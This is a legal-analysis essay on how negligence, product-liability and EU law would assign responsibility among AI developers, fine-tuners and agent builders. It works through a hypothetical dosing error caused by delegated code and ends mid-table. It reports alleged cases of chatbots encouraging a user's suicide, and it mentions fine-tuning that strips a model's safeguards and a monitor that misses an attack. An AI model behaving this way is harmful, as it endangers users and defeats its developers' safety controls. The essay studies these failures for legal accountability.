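| Middle: an agent may delegate part of a safety-critical job without passing on the safety requirements, and so accept dangerous code | Probably foreseeable if A trained its model to delegate | Foreseeable, since C designed the delegation | Probably foreseeable if D knew that the agent delegates | Foreseeable if E sells its model for use by other companies' agents |
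| Narrow: C's agent will choose E's model, which will confuse two units in D's calculator and injure a patient at this hospital | Not foreseeable | Not foreseeable | Not foreseeable | Not foreseeable |

B's position under the middle description resembles A's, provided that B knew its customers would build agents that delegate.

The narrow description cannot be right, because even D, which knew it was releasing medical software, would escape liability. The Post Office in *Hughes* would have escaped it too. The broad description excludes no one, so it does not help a court decide which of the companies should pay.

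The middle description fits section 29 best because it comes from a specific failure. If the patient claims that A never tested whether its model relays safety requirements to subagents, then dangerous code from a subagent that wasn't told the requirements is the risk that made the test necessary. If the patient instead claims that A failed to stop its model from helping hackers, a wrong dose caused by a coding error is outside the risk. The description therefore depends on what the plaintiff accuses the defendant of doing wrong. This leaves some room for argument, since a good lawyer will look for the accusation that best fits the injury.

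Courts also use different levels of detail at different stages of a negligence case. Abungu borrows an example from the law professor Jonathan Cardi in which two friends drive home equally drunk, and one hits a mailbox while the other kills two teenagers. They are equally careless, because a jury deciding on breach considers all the dangers of drunk driving. Deciding the scope of liability then requires a closer look at what happened. Cardi found in 2011 that most courts deciding on duty examined the particular injury or risk, and only a handful consistently asked about general categories. A case like the patient's could therefore end before reaching a jury in one state and go to trial in another.

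### Systems whose behaviour nobody can predict

In *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences*, Karnow (1996) argued that these tests would fail for systems of many interacting agents. He assumed that some agents would be created by people and others by agents. His example was Alef, an imaginary air traffic control system built from programs written by aircraft makers, pilots, controllers and Alef itself. Alef solves new problems by comparing them with old ones, and it sometimes picks the wrong comparison. It might treat an aircraft's sudden descent as fuel trouble when the pilot was avoiding a collision.

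Karnow thought that nobody could list such errors in advance, and that rules strict enough to exclude them would destroy the flexibility that made Alef useful. He concluded that courts should treat Alef's bad decisions as superseding causes, like an unexpected storm. In *The application of traditional tort theory to embodied machine intelligence* (2013), he still doubted that negligence or strict liability would be enough to make sellers or users of autonomous robots pay.

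Alef is a weak example for this argument, because Karnow himself accepted that only the type of harm must be foreseeable, and a collision is the first thing anyone would fear from a faulty air traffic control system. A harder case in his article is a hard-drive controller that worked well in most computers but corrupted data when combined with certain new operating systems. He thought no reasonable person could have predicted the cause. Lyu and colleagues found that subagents' work can also fail only in combination. But a developer that has read such findings can foresee this type of failure, even if it can't predict the next one. Karnow noted that foreseeability changes with public knowledge and attitudes, and that courts had come to hold bars liable for drunk drivers, which they once did not. Much of what he thought unforeseeable in 1996 is therefore easier to foresee now.

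Ryan Calo and Yavar Bathaee made related arguments about systems that learn. According to Abungu, Bathaee (2018) says that a model can find patterns humans cannot visualise and solutions they would not expect. If the people who built the model cannot predict what it will do, it seems odd to say that a "reasonable person" should have predicted it. Other scholars add that nobody can know which tests or safeguards would be enough for a system whose failures are unpredictable.

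The best reply is that known unpredictability is a foreseeable risk. Someone who often faints without warning is careless to drive, even though they cannot predict when they will next faint. A developer may not know which mistake its agent will make next and still know that it makes dangerous ones. The developer can limit what the agent may do without approval, test it on safety-critical work, or warn deployers. Abungu also cites a warning from Chan and colleagues that agents which create subagents are harder to oversee, because each subagent is another place where something can go wrong.

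Abungu goes further and argues that developers choose unpredictability. They could build simpler models whose workings people can follow, but they prefer complex ones because those perform better. They also choose to let a system find its own way to a goal instead of programming each step. One objection is that AI companies spend heavily on research into how their models work. Abungu answers that they still put performance ahead of understanding.

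This argument is less convincing for coding agents than for some other systems. The simpler alternatives Abungu mentions include decision trees, which sort cases through a series of fixed questions and could not have rewritten D's calculator. A court would learn more by examining narrower design choices, such as whether an agent may call an outside model without permission and whether subagents automatically receive the customer's safety rules.

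Foreseeability also does not prove carelessness. Every capable model is somewhat unpredictable, so if releasing an unpredictable model were always careless, developers would effectively be strictly liable. Abungu's proposal avoids this. Judges deciding on duty would accept that autonomous agents may physically injure people through malfunction, misuse or a conflict with human intentions. Juries would then examine the facts of each case to decide breach and proximate cause. This division seems sensible because it gives the patient a trial without guaranteeing that A loses.

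### California's ban on blaming the machine

California addressed part of this dispute in AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, which bars the defence that an AI system acted autonomously. The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) explains that the bill was meant to stop defendants from treating an AI system's conduct as an independent cause. It gives the example of a company that sells navigation software without testing how it handles construction zones. A car using the software speeds up at an unmarked road closure and injures a pedestrian. The company cannot avoid liability by arguing that the software decided to accelerate, but the pedestrian must still prove that the company designed or tested the software badly.

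The ban was mostly preventive. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Artificial intelligence* (2025) found no defendant that had succeeded with such a defence, and its only example of an attempt was Air Canada's argument about its chatbot. In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, called it a "simple but powerful guardrail". But according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, acknowledged that it did not make it easier for plaintiffs to prove their cases.

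Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts would exclude any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. In September 2025 the Senate added a subdivision that lets defendants present other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of another person or entity. This largely resolves the concern, and it makes TechNet's further claim that the bill would impose strict liability hard to accept. But TechNet was right that the bill gives courts no method for dividing fault, a gap that Srinivasan and Yao also noticed.

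The preserved defences also allow part of the banned argument. A cannot deny liability on the ground that the orchestrator chose E's model by itself, but it can use that choice as evidence that no reasonable developer would have foreseen the injury. The statute does not specify how generally to describe the harm, so a court must still choose among the broad, middle and narrow descriptions.

The wording is also unclear when more than one company's AI is involved. The ban seems to cover the AI system that the defendant developed, modified or used. A did none of these with E's model, so A could argue that it can still blame that model's autonomous mistake. D's version of this argument is weaker because D probably used E's model through C's agent, even if it did not know. The patient would answer that the orchestrator helped to cause the injury and that A cannot separate the orchestrator from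 E's model. To blame E for part of the harm, A has to show that E was at fault as a company. A mistake by E's model may not be enough, because E could have taken reasonable care and still sold a model that sometimes confuses units.

### Letting a malfunction stand as evidence

A patient who shows that the harm was foreseeable must still prove that A was careless, and A holds most of the evidence. Expert witnesses may also be hard to find. Ramakrishnan points out that many independent specialists used to work for the leading developers, may still own shares in them, and depend on them for access to models.

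His solution is a malfunction doctrine. A plaintiff who proves that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way could take the question of breach to a jury without other evidence of carelessness. The jury could infer carelessness from the malfunction but would not have to. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove it was careful. The idea extends *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), an old rule that lets a jury infer negligence from an accident that does not normally happen without negligence. Many states already have a similar rule for products that plainly malfunction.

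Ramakrishnan suggests several possible definitions of a malfunction: conduct that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, that violates a clear expectation of safety, or that contradicts the developer's specific intentions. A chatbot that encourages a user to commit suicide, as some lawsuits against OpenAI allege, would easily qualify. He expects that plaintiffs in such extreme cases could often find evidence of carelessness anyway, so the doctrine would mainly save them money and make the outcome more certain.

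The doctrine would help the hospital patient less. Confusing milligrams with micrograms violates a clear expectation about medical software, but it is not a crime. The malfunction is also evidence against E, whose model produced the faulty code. To use the doctrine against A, the patient would have to show that the orchestrator malfunctioned too, for example by dropping a safety requirement that D had given it. Even then, the flaw could have come from A's training, B's fine-tuning or C's design.

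The doctrine also doesn't help prove cause in fact, which may be the harder problem. Suppose A could have tested for bad delegation for $500,000 a year. Customers use its model for 1,000,000 delegated jobs on safety-critical software each year, and one job in 100,000 leads to a $1,000,000 injury, for a total of ten injuries and $10 million in harm. If testing would have prevented two of the ten, it would have saved $2 million, so A was careless to omit it. But if nothing distinguishes this patient from the other nine, there is only a 20% chance that testing would have prevented this injury. The law requires more than 50%, so A does not owe the patient anything even though it was careless.

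Herbosch suggests borrowing a rule from medical malpractice, under which some courts compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery when they cannot prove that better treatment would have saved them. If a court applied this rule to A's omission, the hospital patient would recover 20% of the loss, or $200,000. Courts have mostly confined the rule to medical malpractice, so the patient would need to persuade a court to extend it to a software developer.

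## Treating the original model as a component part

The 20% problem arises because a negligence claim against A depends on what A failed to do. In a product liability claim, the patient would instead have to show a defect in what A sold. Courts have often had to decide when a supplier of parts or materials must pay for an injury that the finished product causes. On one view, these decisions already settle whether A is liable, because A sells a base model much as other companies sell engines or industrial chemicals, and B and C build it into something else.

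### The rule for suppliers

Under section 5 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a component supplier is liable if the component was itself defective and the defect caused the harm. If the component was sound, the supplier is liable only if it substantially took part in integrating the component into the design of the finished product, the integration made that product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

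The Tennessee Supreme Court's *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001) illustrates the rule. Davis worked on a press line at a microwave-oven factory in Memphis. Komatsu had made the presses, each with an infrared light curtain that stopped the line if anything broke the beam. Another company had laid out the line with a robot inside the area that the last press's curtain protected, so the line could run only with that curtain switched off. Davis reached in to remove a piece of scrap, a colleague restarted the line, and the press crushed his hand. A federal trial court ruled for Komatsu, partly because the press had been safe when it left Komatsu's factory. When the appeals court asked whether Tennessee law included the component rule, the Tennessee Supreme Court said yes and adopted section 5. It added that every court to face the issue had accepted the rule.

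The main reason for the rule is practical. Without it, suppliers would have to hire experts to inspect machines they had no part in designing, even though the company that designed the machine already has such experts and is already responsible for the result. A would be worse off than most suppliers because it would need pharmacists to check D's calculator, structural engineers to check a bridge-design program, and the relevant experts for every other customer.

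Under the Restatement's comments, a supplier does not substantially participate merely by building a part to the buyer's specifications or answering technical questions about it. A supplier that designs a part specifically for the finished product, or helps redesign the product to accept the part, may meet the test. A is therefore probably safe if it only sold its model and published instructions for using it. It is more exposed if its engineers helped C design how the agent delegates.

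### Silicone, coffee beans and asbestos

The closest precedents for a general-purpose model may be cases about raw materials, which can have even more uses than an engine. In the California Court of Appeal's *Artiglio v. General Electric Co* (1998), women with silicone breast implants sued General Electric, which had supplied silicone to the implant manufacturer. They argued that it should have warned its customers of the potential dangers. General Electric won, and the law firm Reed Smith (1998) concluded that bulk suppliers of raw materials still had some protection in California. That protection applies only if the material is not inherently dangerous, the supplier sells it in bulk to a sophisticated buyer, the buyer changes it substantially, and the supplier has little role in designing the finished product.

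A's sale to B fits most of this description, but B may not count as a sophisticated buyer. In *In Re Silicone Gel Breast Implants Products Liability Litigation*, the foam supplier Scotfoam argued that the implant makers knew more than it did about the dangers of using its foam in implants. B and C may know more than A about medical software, but A probably knows more about why its model behaves as it does, so the buyer is not the expert if the fault lies in that behaviour.

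The protection also does not cover a material that is itself bad. Fischer (2002) notes that courts seldom hold raw-material suppliers liable, but cites an older Restatement's example in which the supplier of coffee beans contaminated with arsenic would be liable. The protection does not cover every injury caused by a sound material either. Advocate Magazine's *Appellate Reports and Shorter Takes* describes a case in which a worker blamed his lung disease on metal fumes and on dust from mould-making materials. The California Supreme Court let him sue the suppliers because the materials had allegedly hurt him directly while he was using them, not through someone else's finished product.

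In *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), a U.S. Supreme Court case, the danger came from a part that someone else added later. Five companies had made pumps, turbines and other equipment for three Navy ships. The equipment needed asbestos to work properly, but the companies delivered much of it as bare metal and the Navy added the asbestos. Two veterans developed cancer. They apparently believed the Navy was immune from suit, and the asbestos makers had gone bankrupt, so the veterans and their wives sued the equipment makers for failing to warn them.

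The Supreme Court held that a manufacturer must warn about a part added later if its product requires that part, if it knows or has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous, and if it has no reason to believe that users will realise this. The court rejected the equipment makers' argument that they owed no duty to warn about parts they had neither made nor installed. It also rejected the appeals court's rule that they could be liable if they could foresee that someone would add asbestos, because a manufacturer cannot imagine and warn about every dangerous combination.

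*DeVries* applies only in maritime law, and state courts disagree about the question. Its rule is also more favorable to injured people than the Restatement's. The law firm Faegre Drinker explains in *A Component Part Supplier's Duty to Warn* that, under section 5 of the Restatement, a supplier generally has to warn only about the risks of its own product.

Drawing on *DeVries*, Sharkey (2024) suggests in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that the maker of an image generator might have to warn people or build in safeguards once it learns that others are fine-tuning its product on child sexual abuse material. That may be a good rule, but it is hard to derive from *DeVries*, because the Navy's pumps needed asbestos, whereas an image generator works without abusive training material. The Court also left the equipment makers' liability undecided and sent the case back for the trial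 court to apply the new test.

In the dose-calculator case, C's agent corresponds to the pump and E's model to the asbestos. If the agent cannot write code without calling an outside model, and C has reason to know that calling one is likely to make the agent dangerous, C should warn D. If the agent could have run every subagent on B's model, E's model was optional and *DeVries* imposes no duty to warn. *DeVries* helps the patient even less in a suit against A, because A's model does not need E's.

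### Five factors for dividing responsibility

*AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (Botero Arcila, 2025) uses the law on components and raw materials to suggest how courts should treat companies that program, fine-tune or implement an AI system, or supply parts such as labelled data. It proposes five factors, which the table applies to A, B and E.

| Factor | A, developer | B, modifier | E, outside provider |
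|---|---|---|---|
| Relative expertise | Knows the base model best, but may know nothing about drug doses | Knows what it changed, and may know medicine if it fine-tuned the model for medical work | Knows how often its model makes coding errors, but may know nothing about drug doses |
| The most efficient moment for a safety measure | Could train the model once to pass on safety requirements, for every customer's benefit | Could check that fine-tuning has not weakened this behaviour | Could reduce unit errors in general, but D could test this calculator more cheaply |
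| Context of deployment | General use | General or medical, depending on its market | Unknown unless the orchestrator mentioned patients |
| Whether it should foresee the specific use and risk | Delegated work on safety-critical software, if it sells the model for coding agents | The same, and hospital use if it sells to medical companies | Faulty code, and perhaps requests from other companies' agents |
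| Participation in the outcome | Influenced how the orchestrator delegated | Influenced the same behaviour, perhaps for the worse | Its model wrote the faulty code |

The factors are most useful when applied to B, because nearly all of them depend on the market B served, which the patient can probably discover. If B fine-tuned the model for hospital software, it had the expertise, knew the context and should have foreseen the risk. If B made a general coding model, its position is close to A's.

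The factors conflict for E, whose model contributed most directly to the injury but which may have known the least about it. A court would have to decide whether participation matters more than knowledge. A list of factors cannot settle that, so it is more useful for organising the argument than for predicting the result. The factors also conflict for A, which could have reduced the risk for thousands of customers at once but did not know that this customer made dose calculators.

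Relying on foreseeability is also hard to reconcile with the component cases. A New Jersey court held, in a passage that the Tennessee Supreme Court quotes, that a supplier need not anticipate how a sound component might become dangerous in someone else's design. A court that counted foreseeability against A would be going beyond section 5.

### Google as an alleged component maker

The leading decision on treating an AI developer as a component supplier is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. Two former Google engineers had founded the company behind the app. At Google, they had worked on LaMDA, a language model that Google declined to release to the public, citing its safety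 and fairness policies. Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google.

In May 2025 the judge refused to dismiss most of the claims. At that stage the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true and decide only whether they would make Google liable.

The judge first reasoned that Google had not supplied a component if the app merely used technology similar to LaMDA's, which Google had made public. This matters to other AI companies too, because they constantly use one another's published methods. But Garcia also alleged that the app's underlying model was invented and first built at Google, and that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app. The judge found these allegations enough to claim that Google had supplied a component.

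On participation, the judge relied on Garcia's allegation that the app would not have been a product without Google's cloud services and specialised chips. This part of the ruling is less convincing. The judge contrasted Google with a company that had designed car seats together with a car manufacturer, and that another court had found did not participate substantially. It is difficult to see why supplying computing power counts as a larger role in a product's design than helping to design its seats. If it does, almost every developer that runs its model for customers participates in their products. Sayidali, in *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability*, reads the ruling more narrowly, as a warning to suppliers that help to customise and integrate their models. She suggests that they could require safety tests or content filters as a condition of use.

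Garcia alleged that the model was defective because its humanlike manner led her son to read too much into its words. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in conversations. This distinction should be less of a problem for the hospital patient, whose complaint concerns a wrong dose produced by the calculator's faulty code rather than ideas.

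Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that a Google spokesperson denied that the company had made the app or any component of it. No jury considered that denial. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and that the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the dispute. The settlement also covered Google and the founders, and the defendants settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC 17 News, which could not immediately obtain the terms. *Garcia* therefore shows that a claim like this can survive an early challenge, but it does not establish that Google supplied a component or that the component was defective.

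### How a model differs from an ordinary part

It is hard to call a component defective without knowing what it is for. A brake that cannot stop a car is plainly defective, but a model that is unreliable with drug doses may be excellent at translating letters. This favours A, though less so if A itself narrowed the model's intended uses. If A trained and advertised its model to manage subagents, a tendency to lose safety requirements when delegating tasks is a failure at that purpose.

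A steel supplier has no contact with the steel after delivery, but A may run the model on its own computers, see some of how customers use it, and change it while their products are in use. Suppose C tests its agent in June and finds that it reliably passes on safety requirements. In July, A updates the model and the agent begins to leave them out. A is then like a brake supplier that changes the brakes on cars already on the road, and can hardly claim that it had no role in the finished product. Sharkey adds that manufacturers can have a duty to warn about serious risks they discover after a sale, so testing a model before release does not end the developer's responsibility. If B downloaded A's model and runs its own copy, the comparison with steel fits much better.

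Srinivasan raises a different problem. The component rule assumes that a manufacturer chose the parts in advance, but an orchestrator may choose them while it works. A court would have to decide whether C assembled a product containing E's model even though C never specified that model.

Treating C as the assembler seems reasonable. If a car company let a machine pick bolts from any supplier's bin, it would still be the manufacturer, and letting the machine choose would be part of how it designed the car. C similarly decided which models its agent could call and what checks the agent would make first. The argument is weaker if D added E's model to the list, or if E's system passed the work to another company without telling anyone. In the second case, perhaps no business considered how the parts would fit together. The component rule protects suppliers because someone else is responsible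 for the design, so it is much harder to justify if nobody had that responsibility.

A more basic difficulty is that D's calculator does not contain any of these models. A's model is arguably a component of C's agent, but the agent is a tool that D used to make the calculator, more like a welding robot than a part of the car. Section 5 covers harm from a product into which the component was integrated. To use it against A, the patient would have to argue that the agent was a defective product and that its defect caused the injury through the calculator. This argument is possible because product liability protects bystanders, but it adds a step that the plaintiffs in the silicone and asbestos cases did not need.

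E's case is different because the code its model wrote is inside the calculator. That code looks like a defective component in the plainest sense, closer to the contaminated coffee beans than to the silicone. E would reply that it sold a service and that code written on request for one customer is not a product. Courts have traditionally not applied strict liability to professional services and have required reasonable care instead. A human programmer hired by D could make the same argument, but E's version may be weaker because E sells the same automated system to everyone.

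### Is product liability the right framework?

Ramakrishnan doubts that product liability suits general-purpose models, though he accepts that courts may be moving towards treating software as a product. *Garcia* is one sign of this, and in 2025 a Missouri appeals court held that Lyft's app is a product.

His first concern is that product liability depends on sale or distribution. Suppose a developer uses an unreleased model as its own online sales agent, and the model encourages a stranger's delusions until he attacks his brother. Nobody sold or distributed the model, so the brother has no product liability claim. Courts could define distribution more broadly, but everyone in a defective product's chain of distribution can be liable, so a hobbyist who put a free model into a free app might then have to pay for a flaw that came from the developer. This objection does not help A, which sold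 its model. If A had given the model away with no commercial motive, the patient would probably have only a negligence claim.

Ramakrishnan also argues that jurors in a product case concentrate on the finished design, when the failure may lie in how the company tested or monitored its model. Training finds a model's weights by automated trial and error, so nobody designed them in the ordinary sense. Asking jurors to imagine "an alternative design" may therefore confuse them. He gives the example of a developer that uses a separate model to watch for misuse. If the monitoring model misses an attack, the product claim may depend on whether that model was technically part of the product customers bought, which has nothing to do with whether the developer was careful.

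Sharkey sees the focus on the product as an advantage because developers' practices are often opaque, and an injured person has a better chance of showing what the product did. She would let courts treat AI as a product, whether or not it is tangible, because of the scale of harm it can cause. She has also argued that plaintiffs can cite choices about training data and testing in a product case. Ramakrishnan agrees, but thinks product liability will sometimes distort how much those choices matter. He acknowledges that many states let plaintiffs bring a negligence claim alongside a product claim, but worries that confusion over one will affect the other.

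A further objection is that product liability developed to protect consumers, and some courts still judge a product's safety by what its buyer would expect. In a 1998 case, people injured by a fertiliser bomb lost their claim against the fertiliser's manufacturer, partly because they could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. The hospital patient is not A's customer either. But D and the hospital expect a dose calculator to give safe doses, just as the patient does, so their interests conflict with the patient's much less than a bomber's conflict with the victims'. Ramakrishnan suggests that courts could replace consumer expectations with legitimate safety expectations in general, which is arguably already the European approach.

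The design objection is the most serious for the patient because it affects how much money A might owe. In many states, the patient would have to identify a safer design that would have prevented the injury. If the patient proposes a better-tested version of A's model, the 20% problem applies again. A better alternative would be software that automatically copies the customer's safety requirements into every subagent's instructions. The patient might well prove that this software would have prevented the injury, but it would be a feature of C's agent, so the proof would support a claim against C. California's rule is more favorable to the patient. Once a plaintiff proves that a product's design was a substantial factor in causing the harm, the defendant must show that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

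Herbosch (2025) goes further in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, suggesting that courts could treat poor training data like a manufacturing defect, such as a hairline crack in a bottle. Courts usually treat a model's mistakes as design defects. A manufacturer is liable for a manufacturing defect even if it was careful, and the injured person does not have to propose a better design. If the patient could prove that poor training data made the orchestrator leave out the safety requirement, and that E's model would have used the right units if it had received that requirement, A would owe the full $1,000,000.

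## Fine-tuned models: when responsibility passes to the modifier

A claim against A over poor training data succeeds only if the flaw was already in the model A sold. But B retrained that model before C built an agent on it, so the flaw may have come from B.

On one view, a company that changes a model enough becomes its maker. The modifier chose the new training examples and could test the result before selling it, while the original developer may not know that the modified model exists. If the original developer had to pay for the failures of every model derived from its own, it would in effect be insuring strangers' work, and it might respond by forbidding modifications, including useful ones.

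The opposing view is that A should stay liable for any weakness the descendant inherits. B cannot inspect A's training data and may have little chance of finding a flaw that A's own testers missed. B may also be too small to pay damages. If every change passed responsibility to the modifier, a developer could sell its models through poorly funded companies that retrain them slightly, and those companies would be the only ones left to sue.

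Both sides can agree that A should pay for flaws it left in the model and B for flaws it created. They disagree about who should pay when nobody can tell where the flaw came from, or when a harmless weakness in A's model became dangerous after B's training.

### Alteration in American product law

American strict liability has traditionally covered a product only if it reaches the user without substantial change. *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a decision of New York's highest court, shows how well this rule can protect a manufacturer. A factory bought a plastic-moulding machine with a safety gate that kept workers' hands away from the mould. The gate made it impossible to mould beads onto a cord, so the factory cut a hole in it. A worker's hand went through the hole and into the mould. Although there was evidence that the manufacturer should have expected the change, the court held that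 a manufacturer is not responsible when someone else destroys a key safety feature, however foreseeable that was.

The same court later limited this rule. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), a load fell on a worker using a forklift without its removable overhead guard. The court let the claim continue because there was evidence that the manufacturer had deliberately designed the forklift to work with or without the guard. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a teenage employee lost a hand in a meat grinder whose guard the grocery store had removed. The court held that a manufacturer may have to warn people about the danger of removing a guard even when the removal defeats a design defect claim.

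In many other states, a manufacturer can still be liable after a foreseeable alteration. Courts ask whether the original design was defective given the changes buyers were likely to make, and a jury can divide the blame. The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement takes broadly this approach.

A model's safety training is a little like the gate on the moulding machine. If B deliberately removes it in breach of A's terms, A can rely on *Robinson*. But a model advertised as a base for fine-tuning is closer to the forklift, because its developer designed it for buyers to change. Under *Liriano*, which may matter most in practice, A should probably warn B if A knows that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken the model's safeguards and B does not, even if a court would excuse A's design.

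### What the European directive covers

The EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), or Directive 2024/2853, replaces a directive from 1985. It settles the argument about whether software is a product by counting it as one, both when the customer installs it and when they use it over the internet. The company that develops the software is a manufacturer. The directive mentions AI systems rather than models, but a model is presumably software too.

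Information is not a product, and the preamble gives "the mere source code of software" as an example. E might try to use this exclusion because its model delivered source code. But D turned that code into a working program, and the patient could also argue that E's model is itself a defective product.

A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. Liability is strict, and a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This avoids much of the difficulty that unpredictable systems create in negligence law.

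Manufacturers have a "development risk" defence, which lets them escape liability if they prove that even the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. A could hardly prove this of a tendency to drop safety requirements, because a simple test would reveal it.

The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product, unless it proves that the defect came from the finished product's design or from the instructions it received. This is close to the American component rule, except that the supplier bears the burden of proof.

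### When a modification is substantial

A person who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it to use commercially, counts as its manufacturer. If product safety rules define a substantial change for that kind of product, a court applies their definition. Otherwise, a change is substantial if it both alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and creates a new hazard, changes the nature of an existing one or increases the risk.

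Whether a change counts as substantial therefore depends heavily on the manufacturer's own risk assessment. If A's assessment considered that customers would retrain the model for medical work, then B's medical fine-tuning was foreseen and is arguably not substantial, however dangerous the result. This gives A a reason to write a narrow assessment that leaves more changes unforeseen. Doing so would be risky, because the patient could ask a court to order disclosure of the assessment and then use the omission as evidence of carelessness in a negligence claim.

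Where B did the work also matters. A modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer performs it, authorises it or consents to it. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model on the developer's servers. If A offered B this service, A authorised the change and probably cannot argue that the defect arose after it put the model on the market.

A has a better argument if B downloaded the weights and retrained them on its own machines, although a licence that expressly allows modification might count as consent. According to the preamble, a manufacturer does not consent to the connection of another company's component merely by making it technically possible or not forbidding it. There is no equivalent guidance on modification.

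A manufacturer also keeps control of a product for as long as it can supply updates. It is liable for a faulty update, and for failing to supply one needed to keep the product safe. A would therefore be responsible if its July update made C's agent start omitting safety requirements, as in the earlier example. The same applies to a system that keeps learning after its sale. If the learning changes the system substantially, the law treats it as a new product from that moment, and the ten-year limit on claims starts again.

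### Responsibility that adds up

A remains liable for a defect that was already in its model, even if B substantially modifies the model. B becomes an additional defendant, but can avoid liability by proving that the defect concerns a part of the product that its modification did not affect.

This exemption makes sense for a car, where a garage that replaces the engine should not have to pay if the original brakes fail, but it is hard to apply to a neural network. Fine-tuning can change every weight slightly, and no separate group of weights handles delegation. Some methods keep the original weights and add a small set of new ones, but these can still influence everything the model does. B's best evidence would be a test showing that A's model and the descendant omit safety requirements equally often.

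B may not qualify for the exemption. The directive gives it to people who count as manufacturers because they modified a product. A company that puts its own name on a product is a manufacturer for that reason alone, and manufacturers are liable for defective components they build in. If B sells the descendant under its own brand, the patient can argue that A's model is a component of B's product and that B must pay for the inherited flaw as well.

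The position changes if A gave its model away. The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. If B builds such software into a commercial product, B, not the original author, is liable for its defects.

The directive also covers products that a business supplies free of charge, so charging nothing is not enough to qualify for the exclusion. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, doubts that a free tool on a company's own website would qualify. The same doubt would apply to a company that releases a model's weights to attract paying customers. The hobbyist Ramakrishnan worried about is more likely to qualify, at least if the app has no commercial purpose.

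### Evidence and payment under the directive

A claimant who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. B's training examples and A's delegation tests are obvious things to ask for.

The court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant does not comply, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.

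Another presumption applies when technical complexity makes a defect, or its causal link to the damage, excessively difficult to prove despite disclosure. The claimant then has to show only that the defect or the link is likely. The European Parliament and Council give the example of a claimant who would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

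Companies that are liable for the same injury are jointly and severally liable. Neither D's failure to test the code nor any contract between the companies would reduce what A owes the patient. A company that pays may seek repayment from the others under national law. A small software company can agree with its customer that the customer will not seek repayment.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't purely for business use, and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss. A company that sells an agent under its own brand may therefore have to pay for an injury even if it is not at fault, but not for money the agent loses, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out. Claims for such losses depend on contracts and each country's rules. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*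 (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers are divided over whether to bring back separate AI liability rules.

### Which countries have adopted it

Member states have until December 9, 2026 to turn the directive into national law. The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8. A correction changed this second date from December 9, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

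By late summer, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had adopted their laws and twelve other countries had drafts. Germany's parliament then passed its act on October 8, and the government published it on October 27, according to Januschewsky. Austria still had only a ministry draft on December 4. Reed Smith had found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

A directive binds governments, not private companies, so a patient in a country that misses the deadline would generally have to sue under the older national law. Courts there must still interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can.

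National laws will also differ somewhat. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, note that Finland's draft omits the development risk defence, which most of the countries they compare are keeping. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make it easier for claimants to show excessive difficulty. The directive does not clearly allow such wording, so courts may have to decide whether it is valid.

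Because of the starting date, different laws could apply to models in the same chain. If A put its model on the market in June 2026 and B released the descendant in January 2027, the old law would govern a claim about A's model and the new law would govern a claim about B's. Under the old law, A could argue that software is not a product.

### The one-third test in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which regulates how companies build and sell AI, places duties on a model's "provider", such as documenting how it trained the model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes a provider if its change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission expects this when the modification uses more than one third of the compute (the number of arithmetic operations)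 used to train the original model.

A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per weight for each token, or fragment of text. Suppose A trained a model with 100 billion weights on 50 trillion tokens, B fine-tunes it on 200 million tokens of medical text, and someone else removes its safeguards with 1,000 examples of 500 tokens each.

| Training | Tokens | Operations | Compared with the threshold |
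|---|---|---|---|
| A's original training | 50 trillion | 3 × 10²⁵ | 3 times as large |
| The one-third threshold | About 16.7 trillion | 1 × 10²⁵ | – |
| B's medical fine-tuning | 200 million | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | About 1/83,000 |
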